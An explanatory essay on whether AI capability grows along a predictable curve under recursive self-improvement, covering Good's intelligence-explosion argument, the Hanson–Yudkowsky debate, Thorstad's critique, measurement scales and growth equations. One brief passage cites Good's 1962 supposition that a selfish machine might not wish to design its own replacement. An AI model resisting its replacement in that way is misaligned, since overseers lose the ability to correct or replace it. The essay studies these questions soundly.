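# Whether intelligence grows along a predictable curve when systems can redesign themselves

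## What a growth curve for intelligence would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the models that will replace them. This raises the question of whether AI's intelligence will grow in a predictable way. Some forecasters expect growth at a constant rate, others a runaway explosion, and others a slowdown. Each forecast describes a curve of intelligence over time. To compare these curves, we need to know what process is supposed to drive the growth and what quantity is growing.

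### Good's argument

The standard account of the process comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a step that Good left implicit. If people built the first such machine, then the machine, being a better designer than they are, could design one better than itself. The step can then repeat. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as a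 chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, each more able than its maker.

Good gave an earlier version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had occurred in any science. This defines a speed but does not specify a curve. Ability that doubled every month for a century would satisfy the definition, and so would a burst that ended after a year. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it "odds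 on" that it has none. He suspected that human brains are no larger partly for mechanical reasons, since a bigger head would make people top-heavy.

Good's argument implies that each machine will be more intelligent than the last, but not by how much. Chalmers addressed this with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising place to attack it. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never total more than about 21 per cent, even though every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires.

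### Recursive self-improvement and its three senses

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the term and plausibly with coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used the variant "recursive self-enhancement" for the rise of a "seed" AI that people design to improve itself. His essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) claimed that when a process able to improve other processes is turned on itself, its growth curve should either flatline or shoot upwards, with hardly anything in between.

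In comments under another of these essays, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson that by "recursive" he meant taking something that grows on its own schedule and making its growth rate depend on its current level. He conceded that most systems with such a loop do not keep improving. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code to run faster, but it optimises no better than before, so a second pass gains nothing. Hanson replied that it is then an open question which AIs would be different. He was right that the presence of a loop does not determine whether a system will keep improving.

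People now use the term for three things that need separate evidence. The oldest is a program that rewrites its own code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a minimally intelligent system that does this repeatedly, without human help, until it reaches or passes human-level intelligence.

A more ordinary case is a laboratory whose AI systems help its staff build the next model. Ord's usage covers this, from the point where people do almost all of the work to the point where AI does most of it. The model that helps is usually not the one being improved, which is why Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The best answer may be the whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and models. Good noticed the difference in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He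 proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

In its strictest use, "recursive self-improvement" refers only to research done without people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark (2026) count a technology as recursively self-improving only once it has fully automated its own improvement.

Evidence about one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. Salvaggio recounts Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's merged code. This is evidence of AI-assisted research, but it does not show whether the company could do without its researchers or whether progress is speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for growth whose rate keeps rising while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Research could therefore be fully automated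 without accelerating, because new ideas may become harder to find, and it could accelerate with people still involved, since the definition holds their number constant but does not require it to be zero. Recursive self-improvement is therefore most useful in its broad sense, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which helps to build the next, whether or not people take part.

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, catalogued the related terms that writers have used since Good and found that most appeared only once. "Intelligence explosion" has lasted, but its meaning has changed. Good meant that machines would become far more intelligent than people, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

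### Four shapes

Growth levels off when its percentage rate falls. It may approach a ceiling, as in Chalmers's series, or continue without one. For example, a quantity that gains the same amount every year grows without limit, but each gain is a smaller fraction of the total. Cunningham and colleagues class any fall in the percentage rate as "fizzling out", even if the growth has no ceiling.

Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant, so every doubling takes the same time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. After one last pull it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down. Each neutron was then producing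 1.0006 successors on average, and some of those successors emerged only after a delay. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached that figure, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both curves are exponential. They differ in generation time, the time that one trip round the loop takes. Much of what people picture as an explosion is exponential growth with a very short generation time. (Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration only, and said that he was not arguing by analogy.)

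When the percentage growth rate rises, growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 4, then 3, with the *n*th taking a year divided by *n*. A hundred doublings then take a little over five years. The pace never stops increasing, but the quantity is finite at every date.

Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits inside 24 months. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so speed reaches infinity after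 four years. Ray Solomonoff had published an argument of this type in 1985. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of Good's argument, because machines could think ever faster without thinking any better.

No physical system can follow the singular curve all the way up. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect friction to bend such a curve into an S well before the critical date, as it typically does in natural systems. They add that nobody knows where friction would set in for automated AI research. So people who disagree about whether growth will be singular or level off may both expect an eventual plateau and disagree only about when it will come.

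### The problem of the vertical axis

All four shapes require a quantity that can be measured in fixed units, as length can. Intelligence has no agreed unit. A test can rank people or machines, but the test's designer decides how many points separate one rank from the next.

Suppose the best AI system scores 100 on some composite test, and the best score rises by 15 points a year. One analyst plots the score itself. Another plots an exponential function of the score that doubles with every 5 points. A third plots 1,000 divided by the difference between 175 and the score.

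| Year | Score | Value that doubles every 5 points | 1,000 ÷ (175 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 115 | 8 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 130 | 64 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 145 | 512 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 160 | 4,096 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 175 | 32,768 | infinite |

The plain score rises in a straight line, so its percentage growth falls from 15 per cent in the first year to about 9 per cent in the fifth. The doubling scale multiplies by eight every year, which is exponential growth. The last column gives a singular curve. All of these curves come from the same tests and rank the systems in the same order. Nobody would seriously choose the last scale, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the data. Reporting the percentage of questions answered correctly would just as easily make the curve level off, because it cannot pass 100.

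Changing the scale used to measure intelligence doesn't change the order of the systems or the date on which each one appeared. "A machine will outdo every living mathematician by 2030" therefore needs no unit, but "Machine intelligence doubles every year" is meaningless until someone specifies one. The same is true of a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

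Chalmers wrote that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admitted only measures that fit ordinary intuition, and required that some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundredfold, count as superintelligence. This may be enough to argue that superintelligence will come, which was his purpose, but it is too weak for a growth curve, since intuition gives little guidance on whether a given machine is ten or a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

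Practical forecasts have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power (more hardware, better hardware and more efficient algorithms multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year. They conclude that capability might then grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. That range reflects both ignorance about AI and the choice of unit. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a score, the score grows linearly over time, but the exponential of the score grows exponentially.

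### Units with a meaning outside the scale

One solution is to measure particular abilities instead of intelligence. Chalmers showed that Good's argument still works with this change. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether the two rise together is an empirical question, and Chalmers thought the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

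Computing power saved is the cleanest unit because a given reduction means the same thing to everyone who pays for chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so efficiency doubles when the computing power needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure doesn't measure how far the newest models have risen above that old level of ability.

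Task length measures the frontier in units of time. The research organisation METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. Hours have a true zero, so two hours is twice as long as one, but a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as difficult. A forty-hour job may consist of forty separate tasks or of one long chain of steps in which an early mistake ruins everything after it. A manager can therefore use a doubled horizon to decide how long a job to hand over, but it is much less clear what the doubling means as a measure of ability. Cunningham and colleagues mention both the time horizon and the Epoch index as common metrics and warn that both have flaws.

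Research output per year is the measure closest to Good's argument, which depends on machines' ability to design better machines. If a laboratory with AI help does in one year what used to take it two, its rate has doubled, however intelligence is defined. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same amount of research. Counting points gained on a benchmark brings back the problem of unequal units, because a point near the top may not represent the same amount of research as a point near the bottom.

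Combining these units can remove the arbitrary scale. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. They multiply the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on the discovery of further efficiencies. Stretching the capability scale raises one of these numbers and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product does not change. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the feedback loop without agreeing on a unit of intelligence. However, the resulting curve is for efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for instance if models reached a hard ceiling.

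## The argument that no orderly curve can be assumed

Each of the four shapes has defenders who can point to some past process that followed it. A more sceptical position is that nobody is entitled to choose among them in advance. It rests on three premises:

1. We may extend a curve beyond its data only if we know that the process behind it will continue.
2. Nobody has built a system even slightly smarter than an average person, so there are no data above that level.
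3. A system that redesigns itself changes the process.

The conclusion is that we may not assume any shape for the growth of intelligence above the human level.

Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole. In an online post of December 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "never an age that predicted the next", and that no fish could have predicted the ape, and no Neanderthal the Cro-Magnon. But he was attacking the idea that human intelligence is the last stage, not discussing growth curves. In a 2010 survey of growth models that Yudkowsky quotes, Anders Sandberg found hardly any models of an intelligence explosion. He thought the problem was so hard because it seems to require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least finding some way to bound their growth rates. The claim that an old curve becomes unreliable when the process behind it changes comes from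 economics, where it is known as the Lucas critique.

### When a curve may be extended

It is too strict to require knowledge that a process will continue before extending its curve. Nobody has such knowledge of any process, yet people still extend curves successfully. In AI, for example, scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Genewein and colleagues describe them as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. If a formula has held for many models and the next model is merely larger, using the formula is better than refusing to forecast.

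Extending a growth curve over a long range can fail badly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls that world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model that extended this curve, the population reached infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model's data were sound, but people began to have fewer children.

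Another problem with the premise is that a good theory can predict what extrapolating a curve would miss. An observer with only the graph of Fermi's reactor would have expected the neutron count to level off after the last pull on the rod, as it had after earlier pulls. Fermi understood how neutrons behave in uranium, so he correctly announced that this time the count would keep climbing. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a mind, and he doesn't expect calculations that precise for AI.

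A more defensible premise is therefore that we may extend a curve only as far as its track record or its causes give us reason to expect the underlying process to persist. This is weaker than the original premise and allows forecasts of the next year or two, but it still rules out extending today's trend to machines a thousand times more capable.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of precedents

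In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Their main disagreement about method was over how far past patterns apply to a new process. Both positions had appeared ten years earlier in a mailing-list thread titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. One writer held that the history of human intelligence shows sudden changes in growth rates but not in levels, and so gives no support to "AI gods in a few weeks". The other replied that he was working out how an abstract self-enhancing system would behave, not using analogies.

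Hanson defended what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan this year's shopping in detail, and the more detail they imagine, the more optimistic they become. Hanson therefore compared the arrival of AI with earlier transitions, such as farming and industry, which each brought faster growth. He distrusted new theories about the distant future because they are easy to invent and hard to check without data.

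Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a well-documented trade-off between inflation and unemployment had stopped holding. The US Federal Reserve had accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, but employers and workers then adjusted their expectations, which changed the trade-off. Yudkowsky thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could fail in the same way, because it describes how fast engineers with human brains have solved a series of problems. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of computing power kept to the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as minds became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates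 should match. He asked whether minds running a million times faster than ours, which would experience the span from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

This argument is convincing as a case against the unchanged trend but much less useful as a forecast. Faster thought does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory or run an experiment, and Yudkowsky claimed only a qualitative prediction, "way up". Hanson's warning applies to Yudkowsky here, because quantities such as the "difficulty" of improving chips are hard to observe, and a theorist can adjust them to fit many curves. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

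His own strong objection was that users of the outside view disagree about what to compare AI with. Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, Hanson with the great economic transitions, and an online commenter with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Each comparison gives a different forecast. Last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to this year's because the two are so similar. The outside view should work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another, and the two men disagreed about whether AI is such a case. Their debate supports the weakened premise, but it produced no agreed way to measure how much a self-improving AI would resemble anything before it.

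### Three readings of "smarter than an average person"

The second premise, that nobody has built a system smarter than an average person, was easy to accept in 2008. Whether it is still true depends on what "smarter" means.

"Better" may mean better at every mental task. The premise is then true if people do better at even one task, and such tasks surely remain. Genewein and colleagues think many mental tasks may still require people even after machines have taken over much other work. But on this reading the premise is not very informative, because a machine could never solve some puzzle and still be an excellent designer of machines.

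A more natural reading is "better on average". Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force added, can become infinite in a finite time. Other examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. Most people could not begin any of these tasks. The machine is far above the average person when the average is taken over such tasks, but it might not be if the average covered everything people do with their minds in an ordinary week, such as calming a child or noticing that a colleague is ill. The result depends on how the tasks are weighted, and there is no natural way to weight them. On this reading the premise is at best doubtful, and for written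 examinations of almost any kind it is false.

Good's loop depends on whether machines are better than humans at AI research. Current systems surpassed the average person some time ago, because the average person cannot do this research at all. They should be compared with the specialists who now design AI, and by that standard the premise, suitably reworded, still holds. Data from OpenAI suggest that AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, and that it does not yet fully automate even the smaller tasks.

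So the average person was the wrong threshold. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related complaint by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that people who predict an explosion tend to place the critical point near human level, though it is unclear why that level should be special. Human level is special only because human researchers currently do the designing. The premise therefore becomes that no system has yet taken over its designers' whole job, done it better than they did, and repeated this for several generations. Several generations are necessary because one system above the threshold would supply only a single point, and many curves pass through any single point.

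### Firms and scientific communities

Groups may provide data above the human level. A large company designs aircraft that no individual could design, and physicists collectively know far more than any one of them. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large organisations instead of single people. Groups have also spent centuries improving the tools and institutions they think with, which has produced roughly exponential economic growth. Yudkowsky describes an argument from this record, which he attributes loosely to Hanson, that a world full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries grows at a steady rate, and that replacing some of them with machines gives no reason to expect anything else.

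*Why AI may not foom*, a post from the same online debates, argues that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would make progress at the rate they do, which the post took to mean decades for each doubling of its intelligence. The comparison is sound at first, but it doesn't settle what happens after the AI improves itself, because the AI is then no longer equal to the researchers, who remain much as they were.

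Groups exceed individuals by having more people, but for many problems more people are a poor substitute for better ones. Yudkowsky's example is that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. He therefore ranked better-designed minds as the most useful way to use a given amount of computing power, followed by larger or faster minds, and then more minds. He admitted that he had little solid data for this.

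The same point came up in the comments on an online announcement of *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025). Kirk-Giannini imagined a machine that could copy a talented researcher called Ava. He thought that *n* copies would contribute about as much as *n* newly hired engineers, and possibly more, since a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A reader replied that this might be true of a few copies, but that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. Both seem right, Kirk-Giannini about small numbers of copies and the reader about large ones.

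Organisations therefore provide evidence about intelligence above the level of one person, and the claim that there is "no data" is too strong. But they grow by adding members and tools while the members' brains stay the same, so they do not provide evidence about systems that redesign their members.

### Tools that make better tools

One objection to the claim that self-redesign changes the process is that people have always used tools to make better tools, as smiths did with hammers. In 2013, when Yudkowsky was writing, Intel's largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors, too many for engineers to design without computers. Each generation of chips was already helping to produce the next, and the trend in transistor numbers stayed regular. If a feedback loop was already part of the process that generated a curve, more of the same loop is no reason to abandon the curve.

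Yudkowsky answers that human brains of essentially constant design have produced all the technological progress on record. People reinvested their gains in instruments, schools and computers, but they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to do the equivalent of both.

This difference is real, but it arrives gradually. A system that writes some of a laboratory's code is closer to the chip designer's computer than to a mind that redesigns itself. As AI does more of the work, human abilities have less influence on the pace, and the old curve becomes a worse guide. The pace then depends on which parts of the process stay fixed. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to a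 research programme that spends a tenth of its time on experiments that cannot be sped up.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and each later catch takes longer. He argues that this growing difficulty comes from the problems and not from the agents who work on them, so replacing human researchers with AIs would not remove it. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and he does not think the researchers had become lazy or less educated.

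Self-redesign changes the researcher but not the stock of undiscovered ideas. A better researcher may still find ideas in areas that nobody has explored. The old curve reflected both the researcher's ability and the stock of ideas, so it cannot simply be extended to systems that redesign themselves. An estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find would still apply to these systems, at least in part.

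### Chalmers's proportionality assumption

In the best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers tries to avoid assuming a growth curve. His 2012 restatement of his 2010 argument has three premises. The first is that human-level AI will exist within centuries. The second is that AI above the human level will follow within decades of that. The third is that AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse will follow within further decades. Each premise applies only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build a successor.

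The conclusion does not specify the shape of the growth. Either a steady climb or a sudden burst followed by a plateau would satisfy it. The sceptical argument therefore bears mainly on the support for the last step, which is the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 version, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increase is a fixed number of points, intelligence rises by equal steps from one generation to the next, while a fixed percentage makes the growth exponential per generation. In both cases, the growth over calendar time depends on whether the generation time shrinks.

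The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains could keep shrinking. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every step to be at least some fixed size. This keeps the argument valid, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that there will always be another step of that size, which Chalmers acknowledged a critic may question.

His positive evidence was a brief observation that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to lead to a large difference in what gets designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from one point on the curve, the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and sceptics don't deny that returns were high then. He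 also objects that it treats intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it's not clear that the machines he designed could design others. Both objections succeed, and one historical comparison cannot show that proportionality would persist through a long series of machines unlike anything yet built.

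Any definite alternative would be just as hard to establish. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes what would follow if machine design were like chess, where adding computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. In the post's model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so it rises barely faster than a straight line. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says we cannot know for sure whether machine design has them.

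### Thorstad's wider critique and the replies

Thorstad criticizes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the risk of bottlenecks, he gives three reasons to doubt it. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The second is that physical limits, such as energy supply and the size of atoms, eventually slow any growth. The third is that exponential increases in computing power have so far brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

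The evidence from chess ratings is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings use Elo points, and a given gap in points corresponds to the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. A rating that climbs in a straight line therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad anticipates part of this objection and invites his opponents to propose measures that have grown exponentially, but he also expects them to explain why those measures matter. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, he notes, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

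Thorstad treats Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in the same way. Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to it by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. He expects an explosion if effort stays high while recalcitrance stays low. Thorstad grants that some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible, such as engineers quickly improving the first computer emulation of a human brain. But he finds no reason to think the quick phase would last long enough to produce a superintelligence.

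Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply by distinguishing a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and far easier to defend, and they model mathematically the conditions under which strong growth could occur. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad dismissed such weaker versions as an entirely different claim. He described them as predicting that AI will keep growing in ability, but not that this growth will accelerate or produce a machine orders of magnitude beyond people. He objected to using "weak" to retreat from what earlier writers had said. He has a point about the history, since the accelerating version is the one he found in the literature, but the weaker claim could be true even if it is new. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*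 takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad's case is strongest as a demand for evidence. He shows that the leading philosophical arguments do not establish sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude. He sometimes goes further, as when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. That claim is also a forecast, and it rests partly on the assumption that past slowdowns will also apply to a new kind of researcher.

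### What the argument licenses

The corrected argument is that existing curves come from processes in which humans did the designing, so they become less reliable guides as machines take over that role. This counts equally against confident forecasts of an explosion based on each improvement helping to produce the next, of a plateau based on declining research productivity in other fields, and of a steady trend based on the straight lines of past growth. Each forecaster needs a reason to think that the relevant cause will persist.

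None of this makes the shapes equally likely. Equal odds are not well defined, because the same history can be linear in one unit and exponential in another, so giving the shapes equal odds in one unit gives them unequal odds in another. Counting precedents doesn't establish the odds either. Yudkowsky lists about a dozen processes, from chess programs to human evolution, whose returns on effort took quite different forms. He denies that any single law covers them, and also that AI's curve is a random draw from the historical ones. Each process was fairly regular, and its curve followed from its causes. He concludes that someone who declares everything unknowable may also be predicting less well than they could.

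Some forecasts are still reasonable, such as that growth will eventually slow, at an unknown date. A trend that has held for years is still the best guide to the next few months if the work behind it has not changed much. It is also reasonable to forecast that faster thinkers will speed up AI research if thinking time is what limits it, but far less if the limit is the wait for experiments. Beyond such forecasts, a single central estimate can mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty grows so quickly that the median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

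## What the growth equations allow

Forecasters who want a reason to expect one shape and not another often write the feedback loop as an equation. The simplest version is

dA/dt = c·A^φ

where A is the level of technology (for AI, usually algorithmic efficiency) and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent φ, the Greek letter phi, measures the feedback: when A doubles, the speed of progress changes by a factor of 2^φ. If φ is zero, the present level of technology makes no difference to the next improvement, and A gains the same amount every year.

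### Three cases and a worked example

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is exactly 1, the rate stays at c and A grows exponentially. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

To see why A reaches infinity when φ is above 1, take φ = 1.5, with c = 1 and A = 1 at the start. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, and each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2 units of time. The table compares this case with φ = 0.5 and φ = 1. The exact solutions, from left to right, are (1 + t/2)², e^t and 1/(1 − t/2)².

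| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At time 0.2, a tenth of the way to the singularity, the highest and lowest curves are only 2 per cent apart. They are easy to tell apart by time 1, but that is already halfway to the singularity.

Real forecasters have a harder task because they do not know c either. They can adjust c so that all three curves pass through 1.22 at time 0.2. The curves then differ by at most about half a per cent up to that point, yet one of them still reaches infinity at about time 2.1. Nobody measures AI progress to within half a per cent, so forecasters can barely tell from early data whether growth will fade or explode. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, list estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency, counting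 all stages of training, that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

### Adding research effort

The simple equation leaves out the people and machines that do the research. Most recent models of AI progress put them in by borrowing a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers doing the same work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat. Researchers removed duplicated text from their web data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of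 training data.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth slows whenever β is above zero. Steady growth then requires ever more effort, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been the pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

How much more effort steady growth requires follows from the equation. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). For this to stay constant, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ times the growth of effort must equal β times the growth of technology. Rearranging gives

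growth of technology ÷ growth of effort = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research. If effort grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, the returns are 1.5, so each doubling of effort sustains one and a half doublings of efficiency. The ratio is useful because λ and β are hard to observe separately, while both growth rates can in principle be measured. But it equals the returns only on a steady path. If effort suddenly starts to grow faster, as it does when a laboratory hands much of its research to AI, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, and until then the ratio understates the returns.

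Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the equation raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 − β + λ. This exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research are above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then adds enough research to produce more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates without more people or chips.

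The table above can illustrate this with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which make the returns to research 2. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology follows the φ = 0.5 column. If the number of researchers grows at half the rate of technology, it follows the exponential column. If AI does the research, it follows the φ = 1.5 column and reaches infinity at time 2. Ideas become harder to find at the same rate in all three cases, and only the supply of researchers differs. But if β were 1.5, the returns would be two-thirds. Technology would then follow the φ = 0.5 column even with fully automated research, and its growth rate would fall. Good therefore overstated his case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

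Ord points out in his Forethought paper that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its AI to make the next system more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of numbers and intelligence.

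A one per cent gain in efficiency may raise research effort by less than one per cent, because people and experiments still supply part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the returns to research by two elasticities, that of research effort with respect to AI capability and that of capability with respect to efficiency. Growth accelerates only if the product exceeds 1, so if the two elasticities multiply to 0.4, the returns must exceed 2.5. In their rough calibration, the product is currently below 1.

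### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asked the same question in words in 2013, calling the central unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He sorted the possible answers by k, which in his reactor example is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

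If k is below 1, the result is a fizzle. In his example, an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. Using natural logarithms, it puts in 1,000 units and gets back 6.91. If it adds these to the original 1,000, it gets back 6.915, and further rounds bring almost nothing. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and building them would not be worth the cost.

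If k is slightly above 1, the world economy moves gradually to faster exponential growth, which Yudkowsky called combustion. He cited Hanson's prediction of doubling times between a month and a year. An explosion requires k well above 1 and a short loop, in which the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

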